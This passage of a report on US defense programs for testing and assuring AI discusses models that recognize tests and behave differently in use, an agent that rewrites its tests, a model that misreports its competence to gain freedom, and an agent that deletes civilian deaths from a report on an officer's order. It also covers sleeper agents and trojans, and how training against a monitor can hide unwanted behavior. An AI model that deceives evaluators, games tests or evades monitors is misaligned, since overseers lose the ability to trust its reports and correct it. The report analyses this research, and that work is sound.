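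This is a problem for guarantees that rely on smoothness. If a model's answers change abruptly around a few tokens, a value of *K* that holds everywhere may have to be so large that the guarantee is useless. A theory could instead give separate limits for different regions, and users could be warned about prompts near irregular tokens.

### How many answers to collect

Another source of uncertainty is that a language model can give a different answer each time someone asks the same question. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, worked out how many answers testers need to compare models reliably. One of them, the statistician Carey Priebe, is DARPA's source for the suggestion about Lipschitz continuity. Their method needs no access to a model's internals:

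1. Ask *n* models the same *m* questions, *r* times each.
2. Turn every answer into a list of numbers with a separate program, and average the *r* lists for each question.
3. Calculate how far apart the averages are for each pair of models.
4. Place every model on a map so that the distances match as closely as possible.

The theorem limits the error in the map. The error shrinks to zero if *n*/√(*mr*) does, under certain assumptions about the answers and provided the models fall into a fixed number of groups that all grow with *n*. If testers double the number of models but keep the same questions, they need four times as many answers per question from each model to keep that ratio constant. Testers could use the map to check whether an updated model still answers like the old one. If every point is within a distance *e* of its true position, two models more than 2*e* apart on the map must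 really differ.

In an experiment with Google's Gemma 2, a small open model, the researchers used two questions, one about outliers in statistics and one about education and social mobility. They treated 5,623 answers per question as the truth and estimated the map from random samples of those answers. The error was below the calculated limit both with 8 models (0.013 against a limit of 0.105) and with 35 models (0.006 against 0.010).

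These figures are not a working guarantee, because the theorem proves only that certain constants exist and doesn't give their values. The researchers chose 0.0005 for one of the constants in their simulations, and a different choice would have changed the limit. The experiments therefore support the way the error shrinks more than any particular number. The comparison also covers only the questions that testers ask, so two models could agree on those and differ on everything else.

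### Models that recognize a test

Everything so far assumes that a model treats a question the same way whether it comes from a tester or a user. A deceptively misaligned model wouldn't, so neither the 3/*n* limit nor a guarantee about natural inputs would apply to its behavior in the field. In the mechanics' example, all the questions in real use would be of a type that never appears in the test.

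A true Lipschitz bound would still hold, because it covers all prompts and doesn't depend on why the model changes its behavior. But suppose a few cues, at a distance of 0.1, switch the model from always behaving well to always behaving badly. *K* must then be at least 10, and a perfect test result would guarantee nothing at that distance or beyond. A proof that *K* is small would rule out such a switch, but no such proof exists for a large language model.

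Predictions based on a model's architecture don't solve the problem either. A trojaned model can have the same architecture as a clean one, and a misaligned model can have the same architecture as an aligned one, because the difference comes from training.

Some AIQ research examines what happens inside models, which is a better reply to the objection. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as toxic language. The paper acknowledges a DARPA contract that SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists as an AIQ award of about $1.8 million to SRI International.

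They found the directions with a method from *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), which other funders had supported. The method trains a simple predictor to recognize a concept from activations, measures which changes in the activations affect the prediction most, gives those more weight and retrains the predictor. After several rounds, the most influential direction represents the concept. On one set of answers, a detector that used this method with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model identified false statements with 94% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, scored 65% when the researchers asked it to judge the same answers. On another set, the detector scored 68% and GPT-4o 67%.

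The AIQ-funded researchers used such directions to change and monitor a model's behavior. To change behavior, they added a multiple of the direction to the model's activations, and their new method adjusts the multiple to the context. Across 11 tasks and four models, average success was between 59% and 88% with this method, compared with between 51% and 74% with a fixed multiple.

For monitoring, they measured how far a prompt's activations lay along the direction. Averaged over all layers, this recognized the concepts with 93% to 97% accuracy, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions. The advantage was much smaller at the best layer, where random directions reached 85% to 96%. As with Anthropic's sleeper agents, the distinctions were probably prominent enough that many directions would reveal them.

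The paper supports the reply only in part. Its results are measured accuracies rather than mathematical guarantees, and like any benchmark score, they depend on the mix of prompts. About half of the test prompts contained the concept. Suppose instead that only one prompt in a thousand contains it, and the monitor is wrong on 3% of prompts with the concept and 3% of those without it. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would flag about 30 without the concept and probably the one with it, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

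The researchers also needed labeled examples of each concept. For test recognition, testers might be able to get these by collecting prompts that look like evaluations and prompts from ordinary use. If they found a direction that separated the two sets, they could try to suppress it and see whether the model's behavior changed. The researchers didn't try this in the AIQ-funded paper, and the direction might track only superficial differences between the sets.

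Such a monitor could also stop working if developers used it in training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which training against a monitor changed the evidence the monitor relied on but left the unwanted behavior in place. Testers who use a direction would therefore need to know whether the developer had trained the model against it.

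## Machines that assess their own competence and uncertainty

AIQ's theories are meant to let people predict how a model will perform. An earlier DARPA program, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), tried to build machines that predict their own performance and update the prediction when the weather or light changes. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* announced the program in January 2019.

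A commander with a reliable forecast can choose which machine to send, decide how closely someone should supervise it, or call off the mission. Jiangying Zhou, who managed the program at the time, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. The number of attempts matters because good results over a few attempts may be luck. If the second car made one mistake in about 100 attempts, its true error rate could plausibly be almost 5%, which is still better than the first car's 10%. If it had made only ten attempts, all without a mistake, the rate could be as high as 26%, and the first car might be safer.

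### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. A system that states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks but succeeds on only 70 is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. This system's score is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

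If it had stated 70% every time, its score would have been

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap.

The second forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone find the 30 tasks that will fail. A system that stated 90% for the 70 tasks it completes and 10% for the 30 it fails would score 0.01. ROC-AUC measures this ability to tell successes from failures, just as it measures a detector's ability to tell trojaned models from clean ones.

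### What DARPA's researchers built

Participants in CAML included BAE Systems and the University of Texas at Austin. UT Austin studied how robots could model the competence of their own perception, according to its *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning*. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that DARPA planned demonstrations on military platforms. DARPA has since completed the program.

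BAE's published results come from a simulator. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a neural network that estimates a car's distance from obstacles. Planer and Sierchio generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second system learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy, so that it could warn an operator that, for instance, darkness was likely to cause errors. It also grouped the network's internal activity into common patterns. If a dark image produced a pattern typical of sunny ones, the network was probably handling the image badly.

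DARPA asked for four measures of such a system. BAE's system identified more than 95% of the conditions that mattered (coverage) and predicted the network's pattern of activity 90% of the time (correctness). Fidelity, which concerns how accurately the system predicts performance, was 80% when it used a simple summary of the conditions and 99% when it used all the detail it had learned. An operator who needs a short message may therefore get a less accurate one. The fourth measure, reliability, is how often the network meets the operator's requirements. Planer and Sierchio illustrated it but gave no result. Because all the images came from one simulator, the figures don't show how well the system would recognize a condition that the simulator left out.

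DARPA also funded work at SRI International that estimates an agent's competence from its internal calculations. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) trained an agent to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to every possible action and estimates the reward still to come, called the value. The researchers treated the agent as confident when one action had most of the probability, and as unconfident when the probabilities were nearly equal.

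Over 1,000 games, the agent destroyed its main target 36% of the time. Its confidence was high when it used attack aircraft but not when it used siege tanks, which it often left wandering around the map. Confidence here measures only how decisive the agent was, and it was almost as high in a group of games where the infantry often died (0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1) as in one where the aircraft destroyed the target (0.36). The value estimate separated the two groups better, at −0.39 and 0.04.

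### Splitting competence into parts

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder developed a related idea called machine self-confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, defined it as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its goals after accounting for uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. In a longer treatment, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, used the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. They divided its self-confidence into five factors:

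- **Alignment with user intent:** whether the software has correctly translated the dispatcher's wishes into a goal.
- **Model quality:** whether its model of the roads and the gang matches reality.
- **Solver quality:** whether its planning program finds good routes in the time available.
- **Expected outcome:** whether the plan is likely to succeed, since even the best route may fail on a difficult map.
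- **Past experience:** how similar deliveries have gone.

Separating the factors helps explain a bad forecast. A dispatcher can give a poor planner more computing time, but that won't help if every route is dangerous. The researchers measured solver quality by comparing the truck's planner with a trusted one. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about equally well. On a map with 45 intersections, a planner that looked ten moves ahead did much worse than one that looked 25 ahead.

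To assess the expected outcome, the agent simulates the task many times and compares the good results with the bad, weighting each by its size. Suppose a robot gains 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 for falling into a crater, and loses one point per move. In 100 simulations, it reaches the goal 70 times, after 30 moves each time, for a score of 70. It falls into a crater the other 30 times, after 20 moves each time, for a score of −120. The good results contribute 0.7 × 70 = 49 and the bad ones 0.3 × 120 = 36, a ratio of about 1.4. If the robot lost 200 points for falling into a crater instead, the ratio would drop to about 0.7, although the chance of success would be the same.

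These simulations rely on the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) therefore had a robot compare its predictions with what its sensors recorded. Their "surprise index" adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If a robot gives four possible positions probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and finds itself in the third, the index is 0.02. When the index falls below a chosen threshold, the robot runs its simulations again and sends the operator a new forecast.

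### Do the reports improve operators' decisions?

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested expected-outcome reports on 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could let it drive itself, take over the controls or abort. On some tasks the screen showed one of these reports, a forecast ranging from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. For some participants the forecast came from the robot's simulations, and for others the researchers chose it at random.

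Participants earned five bonus points if the robot reached the goal, two if they aborted and none if it fell into a crater, and they lost a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand. Someone who left all the driving to the robot would earn 5*q* points on average, where *q* is the robot's chance of success, so aborting was better if *q* was below 40%. A good forecast would help people decide whether to abort.

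Teams failed significantly less often with genuine forecasts than with none. The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call moderate. This figure compares successes, failures and aborts together, and aborts increased when people saw a forecast. Some of the drop in failures therefore came from giving up on difficult tasks, which is reasonable if the forecast is right. How well the robot drove had a larger effect, with a V of 0.35.

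Genuine forecasts did not significantly increase participants' trust in the robot, but people tended to act on a forecast whether or not it was accurate. They took over more when the forecast predicted poor performance and let the robot drive when it predicted good performance. A machine that assessed itself inaccurately or deliberately misreported could therefore mislead its operator.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which 255 people approved or canceled the doughnut truck's deliveries. Participants who saw both the expected-outcome and solver-quality reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. Both experiments used simple simulated tasks and online volunteers, so they are only modest evidence about trained operators under pressure.

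### Can language models predict their own success?

A user can ask a language model, or an agent built on one, for the probability that it will succeed at a task, but the answer is usually too high. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. All were overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

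The researchers also offered models a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that a model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures to decline more contracts and earned more. These models became more cautious but not much better at recognizing which tasks they could do. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, so the losses came mainly from estimates that were too high.

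*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents on 100 harder tasks. A second copy of the same model, which could read files but not run them, estimated the agent's chance of success either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after the work | ROC-AUC before | ROC-AUC after |
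|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from the task's difficulty. Estimates made partway through were not much use either. Claude's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on the tasks the agent went on to complete.

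With an ordinary review, the second copy predicted at least a 70% chance of success for 72% of the tasks that failed. Telling it to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced this to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. A formula fitted to the known results corrected that model's overconfidence much better.

More recent models have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found that every model tested was overconfident about command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, by 38 to 41 points. The models lowered their predictions on the harder of two sets of tasks, but not by enough.

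Overconfidence can also waste a lot of work. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a run in which an AI research agent predicted that its results would improve and called its system strong, although its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. The agent made these predictions after changing code or starting jobs, without checking the results first.

The gap between a model's predicted and actual success rates may close as the model becomes more capable, even if it gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. A model that predicts a 75% chance of success on every task is overconfident by 40 percentage points when it succeeds on 35% of tasks, and perfectly calibrated when it succeeds on 75%. Its ROC-AUC is 0.5 in both cases, which is no better than chance. Evaluators should therefore report discrimination as well as calibration.

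### Does self-assessment transfer to misalignment?

Honest self-assessment could prevent some misaligned behavior. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, but one of the tests is wrong. An agent that recognized that its instructions didn't fit the situation could stop and ask instead of rewriting the test without telling anyone. AI Forge, which the next section covers, includes a challenge on models that recognize their limits.

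In the Colorado framework, this ability belongs under alignment with user intent, one of its least developed factors. Israelsen and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's rewards with the user's preferences, but they know of no technique for checking whether the agent's description of its task includes everything the user cares about.

Without that check, an accurate forecast can hide misalignment. An agent that has learned to rewrite tests might forecast a 99% chance of passing them and be well calibrated. A value estimate like the one SRI examined would also be high, because both numbers would measure success at the wrong goal.

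A deceptively misaligned model could also lie about its competence, either to gain more freedom or to avoid a task. Some methods are more vulnerable to this than others:

| Method | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for a probability | The model's own statements | The model can misreport |
| SRI's analysis of agents | Internal values and action probabilities | Measures success at the goal the agent learned |
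| BAE's warning system | Inputs, internal activity and past results | May miss conditions absent from its training data |
| Expected outcome | Simulations with the agent's own model of the world | The model of the world may be wrong |
| Surprise index | Sensor readings compared with predictions | Misses misbehavior that the agent predicted |
| Brier score | Actual results compared with forecasts | The model may behave differently under test |

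Reading a system's internals avoids the problem of false statements, but SRI's method doesn't carry over easily to language models. These models usually run without a value estimate, and their certainty about the next word is different from certainty about finishing a task. Linear probes might find a better signal in their activations, with the limits described earlier.

Evidence from outside the model is the best protection against a model that consistently exaggerates its chances of success. If it succeeds on 70% of the tasks for which it forecasts a 90% chance, an overseer can read 90% as 70% without knowing why the model exaggerates. This correction fails if the model gives accurate forecasts during testing and false ones in use. The overseer would then have to keep comparing forecasts with results in the field, which works only when failures are visible.

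Better self-assessment could make a misaligned model more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection when an action fails, so an agent that can predict which actions will fail is better able to avoid them. They conclude that overconfidence currently limits several risks from misalignment, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

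## AI Forge and DARPA's funding of alignment research

In the summer of 2023, DARPA held two workshops on trustworthy AI, known as AI Forward. Alignment was one of the most popular themes, and the ideas that emerged included AI systems that can reason about their own strengths and weaknesses. DARPA has since named alignment problems in a national research program, AI Forge, and paid for engineers to try out alignment researchers' ideas in a smaller project, AICRAFT.

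### What AI Forward asked for

DARPA conceived AI Forward before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'* (2023), Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, said systems like ChatGPT were not reliable enough for life-or-death decisions. He compared AI development to building a bridge, driving trucks over it, and rebuilding it differently each time it falls down. He also described what is essentially an alignment problem: an AI system can misunderstand a goal because it doesn't know which ways of achieving it would have side effects.

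DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* lists three research areas for the initiative: theory that sets limits on what a system can do, engineering that makes systems work outside the laboratory, and cooperation between people and machines.

A panel of government experts chose about 200 applicants from companies, universities and government to take part in AI Forward. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, who directed the office, said participants began with roughly 800 ideas on sticky notes, narrowed them to 35, and wrote short papers on those. One popular theme was human-AI alignment, which included systems that recognize what a person intends and ways to describe intent formally. Another was how to characterize social norms, values and human qualities such as creativity. Participants also wanted defenses against the "weaponization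 of values".

The papers helped DARPA choose topics for AI Explorations, small projects meant to start within three months of an announcement and show within 18 months whether an idea is feasible. Fisher expected three. A copy of DARPA's program page on the funding site Granted AI lists one on AI models for scientific discovery and two on how people work with machines. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* is about how to evaluate teams of people and AI. *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) is about adding "friction" to conversations with chatbots so that users stop and think instead of accepting answers too easily.

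None of the three is mainly about misalignment. The closest is probably *BECAREFUL*, a FACT project that includes research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers can unintentionally cause this tendency by rewarding answers that people like.

### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, calls for a DARPA-led program to advance interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. Control covers ways to keep a system doing what people want, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand deliberate attacks. The Federation of American Scientists had earlier urged the government to prioritize AI assurance and security research in the plan.

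The plan named the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as DARPA's partners. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following the September 2026 order to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's tasks include assessing whether adversaries' AI systems contain backdoors.

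In January 2026, the resulting program, AI Forge, brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on research problems. The effort produced a report, which DARPA released on June 1. It sets 15 challenges for university researchers, five in each area. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the partners will revisit the challenges every six months.

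The case for the program is that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, who manages it, argued in a talk to dialogue researchers, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), that commercial developers optimize for speed and usefulness, while national security needs trust that holds up "under fire", and that the market won't close the gap by itself. This is convincing for problems such as keeping an agent from mixing data of different classification levels, but less so for alignment, where AI companies already do a lot of the research. Anthropic, for example, built the sleeper agents and the probes that detected them.

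### Where the report names alignment problems

DARPA's June report, *AI Forge*, describes many AI failures as "failures of intent". One of the two causes it gives is goal misspecification, in which the training objective doesn't capture what people want, as when a coding model learns to rewrite its tests.

The other cause is goal misgeneralization, which DARPA describes as a learned capability that works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for a system that remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a drone trained to follow supply trucks that were all green might skillfully follow a green bus in a new area. If the drone instead loses sight of a truck in a snowstorm, it has the right goal but fails to achieve it, which is ordinary distribution shift. DARPA's wording covers both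 cases, so a university could answer this part of the report with research on reliability alone.

In a third passage, which is harder to interpret as being only about reliability, DARPA tells researchers to assume that an AI agent may not be trustworthy. It gives "internal misalignment" as a basic reason, meaning that the agent's learned goals differ from what its operator intends. In a fourth passage, on testing, DARPA warns that capable agents can learn that they are in a test and game the results. It asks for red-teaming that looks for deception and "goal drift", and for estimates of rare but catastrophic failures.

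All four passages come from the control part of the report. That part's overall aims are models that recognize the limits of their competence and ask for help, reliable records of where each part of a system came from, and firm limits on what agents can do. DARPA also wants operators to be able to correct an agent while it is working, and it wants tests that predict how the agent will perform on a mission.

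DARPA defines "control" as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is broader than the meaning in much of AI safety research, where control usually refers to preventing harm from a model that may be actively working against its overseers. The assumption of an untrustworthy agent fits the narrower meaning, but a model that asks for help when it is unsure would be useful even if its overseers trusted it.

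### What DARPA wants from interpretability

The five interpretability challenges vary in how much they would help against misalignment:

| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Use against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Causes inside the model | Show which internal mechanisms produce a decision, and predict how they act under stress | Could expose a mechanism that changes behavior outside tests |
| Failures after many steps | Find the origin of a failure without access to the model's internals | Begins with a failure that someone has noticed |
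| Automation | Have software produce explanations and keep checking them | Needed for large models, if the explanations are true |
| Agents | Trace goals, plans, memory and use of tools | Could reveal a wrong goal, if the trace is faithful |
| Scientific discovery | Evaluate results that exceed human expertise | Similar to supervising a model more capable than its supervisors |

The first challenge is the most useful for misalignment research. DARPA says that many current methods find only correlations, such as a link between a feature and a decision, and it wants testable claims about causes. In the French experiments on trojans that switch a model's language, for example, an inspector who relied on the features that detected the trigger would know when the trojan was active but not how it worked.

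The challenge on automation addresses the risk that one AI system will give a fluent but wrong explanation of another, and that people will trust the system more because of it. DARPA therefore wants software to verify explanations continuously, and warns that they could otherwise become a "vector for deception."

The main omission is a search for unknown goals in a model that appears to behave well. In the challenge on agents, DARPA says that when a monitor detects a deviation from intended behavior, interpretability tools should produce testable hypotheses about its origin. If an agent misbehaves only when nobody is checking, the monitor detects nothing during evaluation and the investigation never starts. Tools for tracing an agent's goals might still discover the problem, but a researcher could meet the challenge by explaining only known failures.

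Misalignment research also needs realistic models to practice on. DARPA asks for "mission-relevant benchmarks" for interpretability, which would show whether explanations help military users. These benchmarks would not necessarily show whether a tool can find a goal in a model when the tool's developers were not told about that goal.

Civilian funders ask more basic questions than DARPA. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences wants research on what counts as misalignment, how much of it exists in current systems, what mechanisms produce it, and how it changes as models become more capable. It argues that without such research, people will discover failures after deployment and patch the symptoms. DARPA's report mostly assumes that misalignment exists and calls for ways to manage it.

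### Trojans again

The robustness part of the report extends TrojAI's work on trojans to harder conditions. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that training data from the whole internet are clean, and notes that a small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough to plant a backdoor. It asks researchers to limit the influence of suspicious data, to find training methods that resist poisoning, and to detect a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned data. It also asks them to consider attacks at every stage of training, including the later stages that TrojAI had little opportunity to study.

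Tests for a backdoor's effects might help with misalignment, since they don't depend on finding an attacker's files. Restricting suspicious data probably wouldn't help, because a model can learn a wrong goal from data nobody has tampered with.

DARPA is also willing to accept some risks that worry alignment researchers. In continual learning, a model keeps learning while in use. The report says the benefits of this outweigh the risks, and raises the question of how to protect the process from attackers. But the model can also drift from its intended goal without an attack.

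### Who can apply, and on what terms

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects that last up to a year and cost $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", with several awards each year. Participants are to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably under an open-source license, and DARPA told universities not to respond if they couldn't accept this.

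GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that first-round funding is capped at $1.5 million per project. The cap includes salaries and overhead but not cloud computing, which applicants estimate separately. Excluding computing from the cap is a significant benefit for academics, who often can't afford to experiment on the largest models. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge. The nonprofit Riverside Research collects the proposals, and a governing council chooses teams to present their ideas in person or online and then picks the winners.

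Only US universities and military academies can lead projects, so an alignment nonprofit such as ARC would have to join through a university, with Riverside's approval. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. The rules also exclude national laboratories, federal agencies and federally funded research centers from project teams. A similar exclusion applies to university-affiliated defense laboratories, such as the one at Johns Hopkins. Together, these exclusions would cover all of TrojAI's testing partners.

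It is unclear who will check AI Forge's results. The steps GovSignals lists for the program end with a demonstration to the governing council. Marge's slides include shared infrastructure for test and evaluation, but they don't describe a separate team with hidden test cases like the one TrojAI had. A demonstration can show that a tool works on examples its makers chose, which is much weaker evidence than a blind test.

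DARPA offers participating companies credibility in national security, access to university talent and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Researchers need the companies' cooperation to study the most capable models. But through their involvement, developers will also influence the tools that others may use to judge their products, so independent testing would be especially valuable.

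Nearly 130 universities responded to the request for information. In August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects. No award appears to have been publicly announced between then and early December.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round, in four areas instead of three. The new area, AI assurance, covers verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. Interpretability has shrunk to two challenges. One is to predict emerging failures early enough to act, which is closer to what misalignment research needs than explaining a failure afterward. Control now includes AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. These systems are a major concern in AI safety because their mistakes could affect the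 models they help build.

### AICRAFT's two-week experiments

DARPA funded alignment researchers more directly, though on a tiny scale, through AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent). AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, runs this pilot project. Its premise is that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, while the United States has many more machine learning engineers than alignment specialists. AICRAFT therefore lends each researcher a team of engineers and a manager.

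Applications closed on March 27, 2026. Researchers had to describe a testable idea in control, alignment or interpretability in 500 words, and say what result they would look for after two weeks. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers. Each would spend about four hours in total advising the engineers, who would do at least 60 hours of work. Each researcher would receive $1,000 and a final report. The most promising project might continue for three months.

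AICRAFT's six 60-hour projects total 360 hours, about nine weeks' work for one full-time engineer. That is enough to test whether some ideas deserve more attention. For example, a team could check whether the probe that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents also works on another existing model with a hidden goal. It would struggle to put a large model through long, varied training to see whether a goal emerges on its own. AICRAFT is therefore better suited to quick tests of methods than to finding out whether they work on misalignment that nobody planted.

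A failed two-week sprint would also be hard to interpret, because the idea may be wrong, the engineers may have misunderstood it, or it may have needed more time. But AE Studio specifically wanted risky ideas that might otherwise go untested, and even a rough first result can be useful for those.

### Shared problems, different aims

DARPA's programs might mean that defense and alignment researchers now have much the same goals. Or DARPA may be using alignment terms for the more familiar goal of building machines that work reliably and obey their operators.

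There is good evidence that defense and alignment research share an interest. A commander can't depend on an agent that behaves well in exercises but pursues another goal in battle, whether an enemy planted that goal or it arose in training. The report's concerns about deception and about agents that recognize tests also go beyond ordinary reliability problems, such as dirty sensors and unfamiliar weather.

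The report's treatment of whose intentions count supports the second interpretation. It moves from "human intent" to "operator intent", and its conclusion calls for AI whose performance is "aligned with our national security interests." None of its 15 challenges is about when a model should refuse an order, or about social norms and values, which were a leading theme at AI Forward three years earlier.

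An agent that removes civilian deaths from a report because an officer told it to has followed its operator's intent. If misalignment means pursuing goals that developers and users did not intend, the agent may not be misaligned, although many people would consider its behavior wrong. Obedience is part of alignment in this sense, but it doesn't determine what an AI system should be willing to do.

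This disagreement matters little for detection, since a tool that reveals an agent's hidden goal is useful whatever people think the goal should have been. The disagreement matters more for methods that change behavior, because a technique that makes an agent follow its operator's instructions again could also override a justified refusal.

AI Forge therefore partly overlaps with alignment research, most strongly in interpretability and testing. How much it contributes to alignment will depend on which projects it funds, because the challenges are broad enough for a university to work on either the drone in the snowstorm or the drone that follows the bus.

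## How the Pentagon tests generative AI, from Task Force Lima to the 2026 directives

DARPA's research may take years to produce usable tools, but the Pentagon already has to decide which language models its staff can use and how to test them. In August 2023, the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to study generative AI. The task force closed in December 2024. Since then, the Pentagon has adopted AI much faster and has had fewer people to test it.

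### What Task Force Lima recommended

CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* reports that military units had found many possible uses for language models, in both operations and office work. They had more trouble turning small trials into services that everyone could use. They lacked computing power and people who understood the technology, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules suited hardware better than software that keeps changing.

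The task force also identified technical problems: models make things up, nobody can fully explain their answers, they have security weaknesses, and testers have few good ways to evaluate them. The list doesn't mention misalignment. The task force concluded that leaders should use generative AI only where it is well suited, and that users should understand its limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety or security.

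The task force's most useful recommendation for assurance was to put testers inside trial projects, where they can see how people use a model. It also wanted the military to expand its own secure chatbots, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that staff wouldn't paste sensitive information into commercial ones. It called for more research on "classification by aggregation", in which harmless facts become secret when someone combines them. IARPA's BENGAL program now works on a similar problem.

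The task force recommended its own closure and divided its work among permanent offices. The CDAO became responsible for finding and adopting new ways to test generative AI, in coordination with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether military equipment works in realistic conditions. The CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, then created an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out the task force's recommendations. The cell's main job is deployment. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* quotes the CDAO as saying the cell's purpose is to "accelerate and scale" the use of AI tools. The cell also pays for testing infrastructure, and CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* offers a toolkit for generative AI assurance.

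### Eight hundred findings about medical chatbots

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by having people or programs try to make it fail. The CDAO ran a red-teaming exercise with a cash bounty in spring 2024, then a pilot in military medicine, whose results it announced in January 2025. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, organized the pilot, and more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services.

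The participants tested how well three popular language models could summarize clinical notes and answer questions as a medical advice chatbot. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that participants had clear instructions to simulate real situations, using fictional cases to protect patients' privacy (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*, 2025). The organizers hid the models' identities to prevent bias, and the Pentagon didn't name the models afterward.

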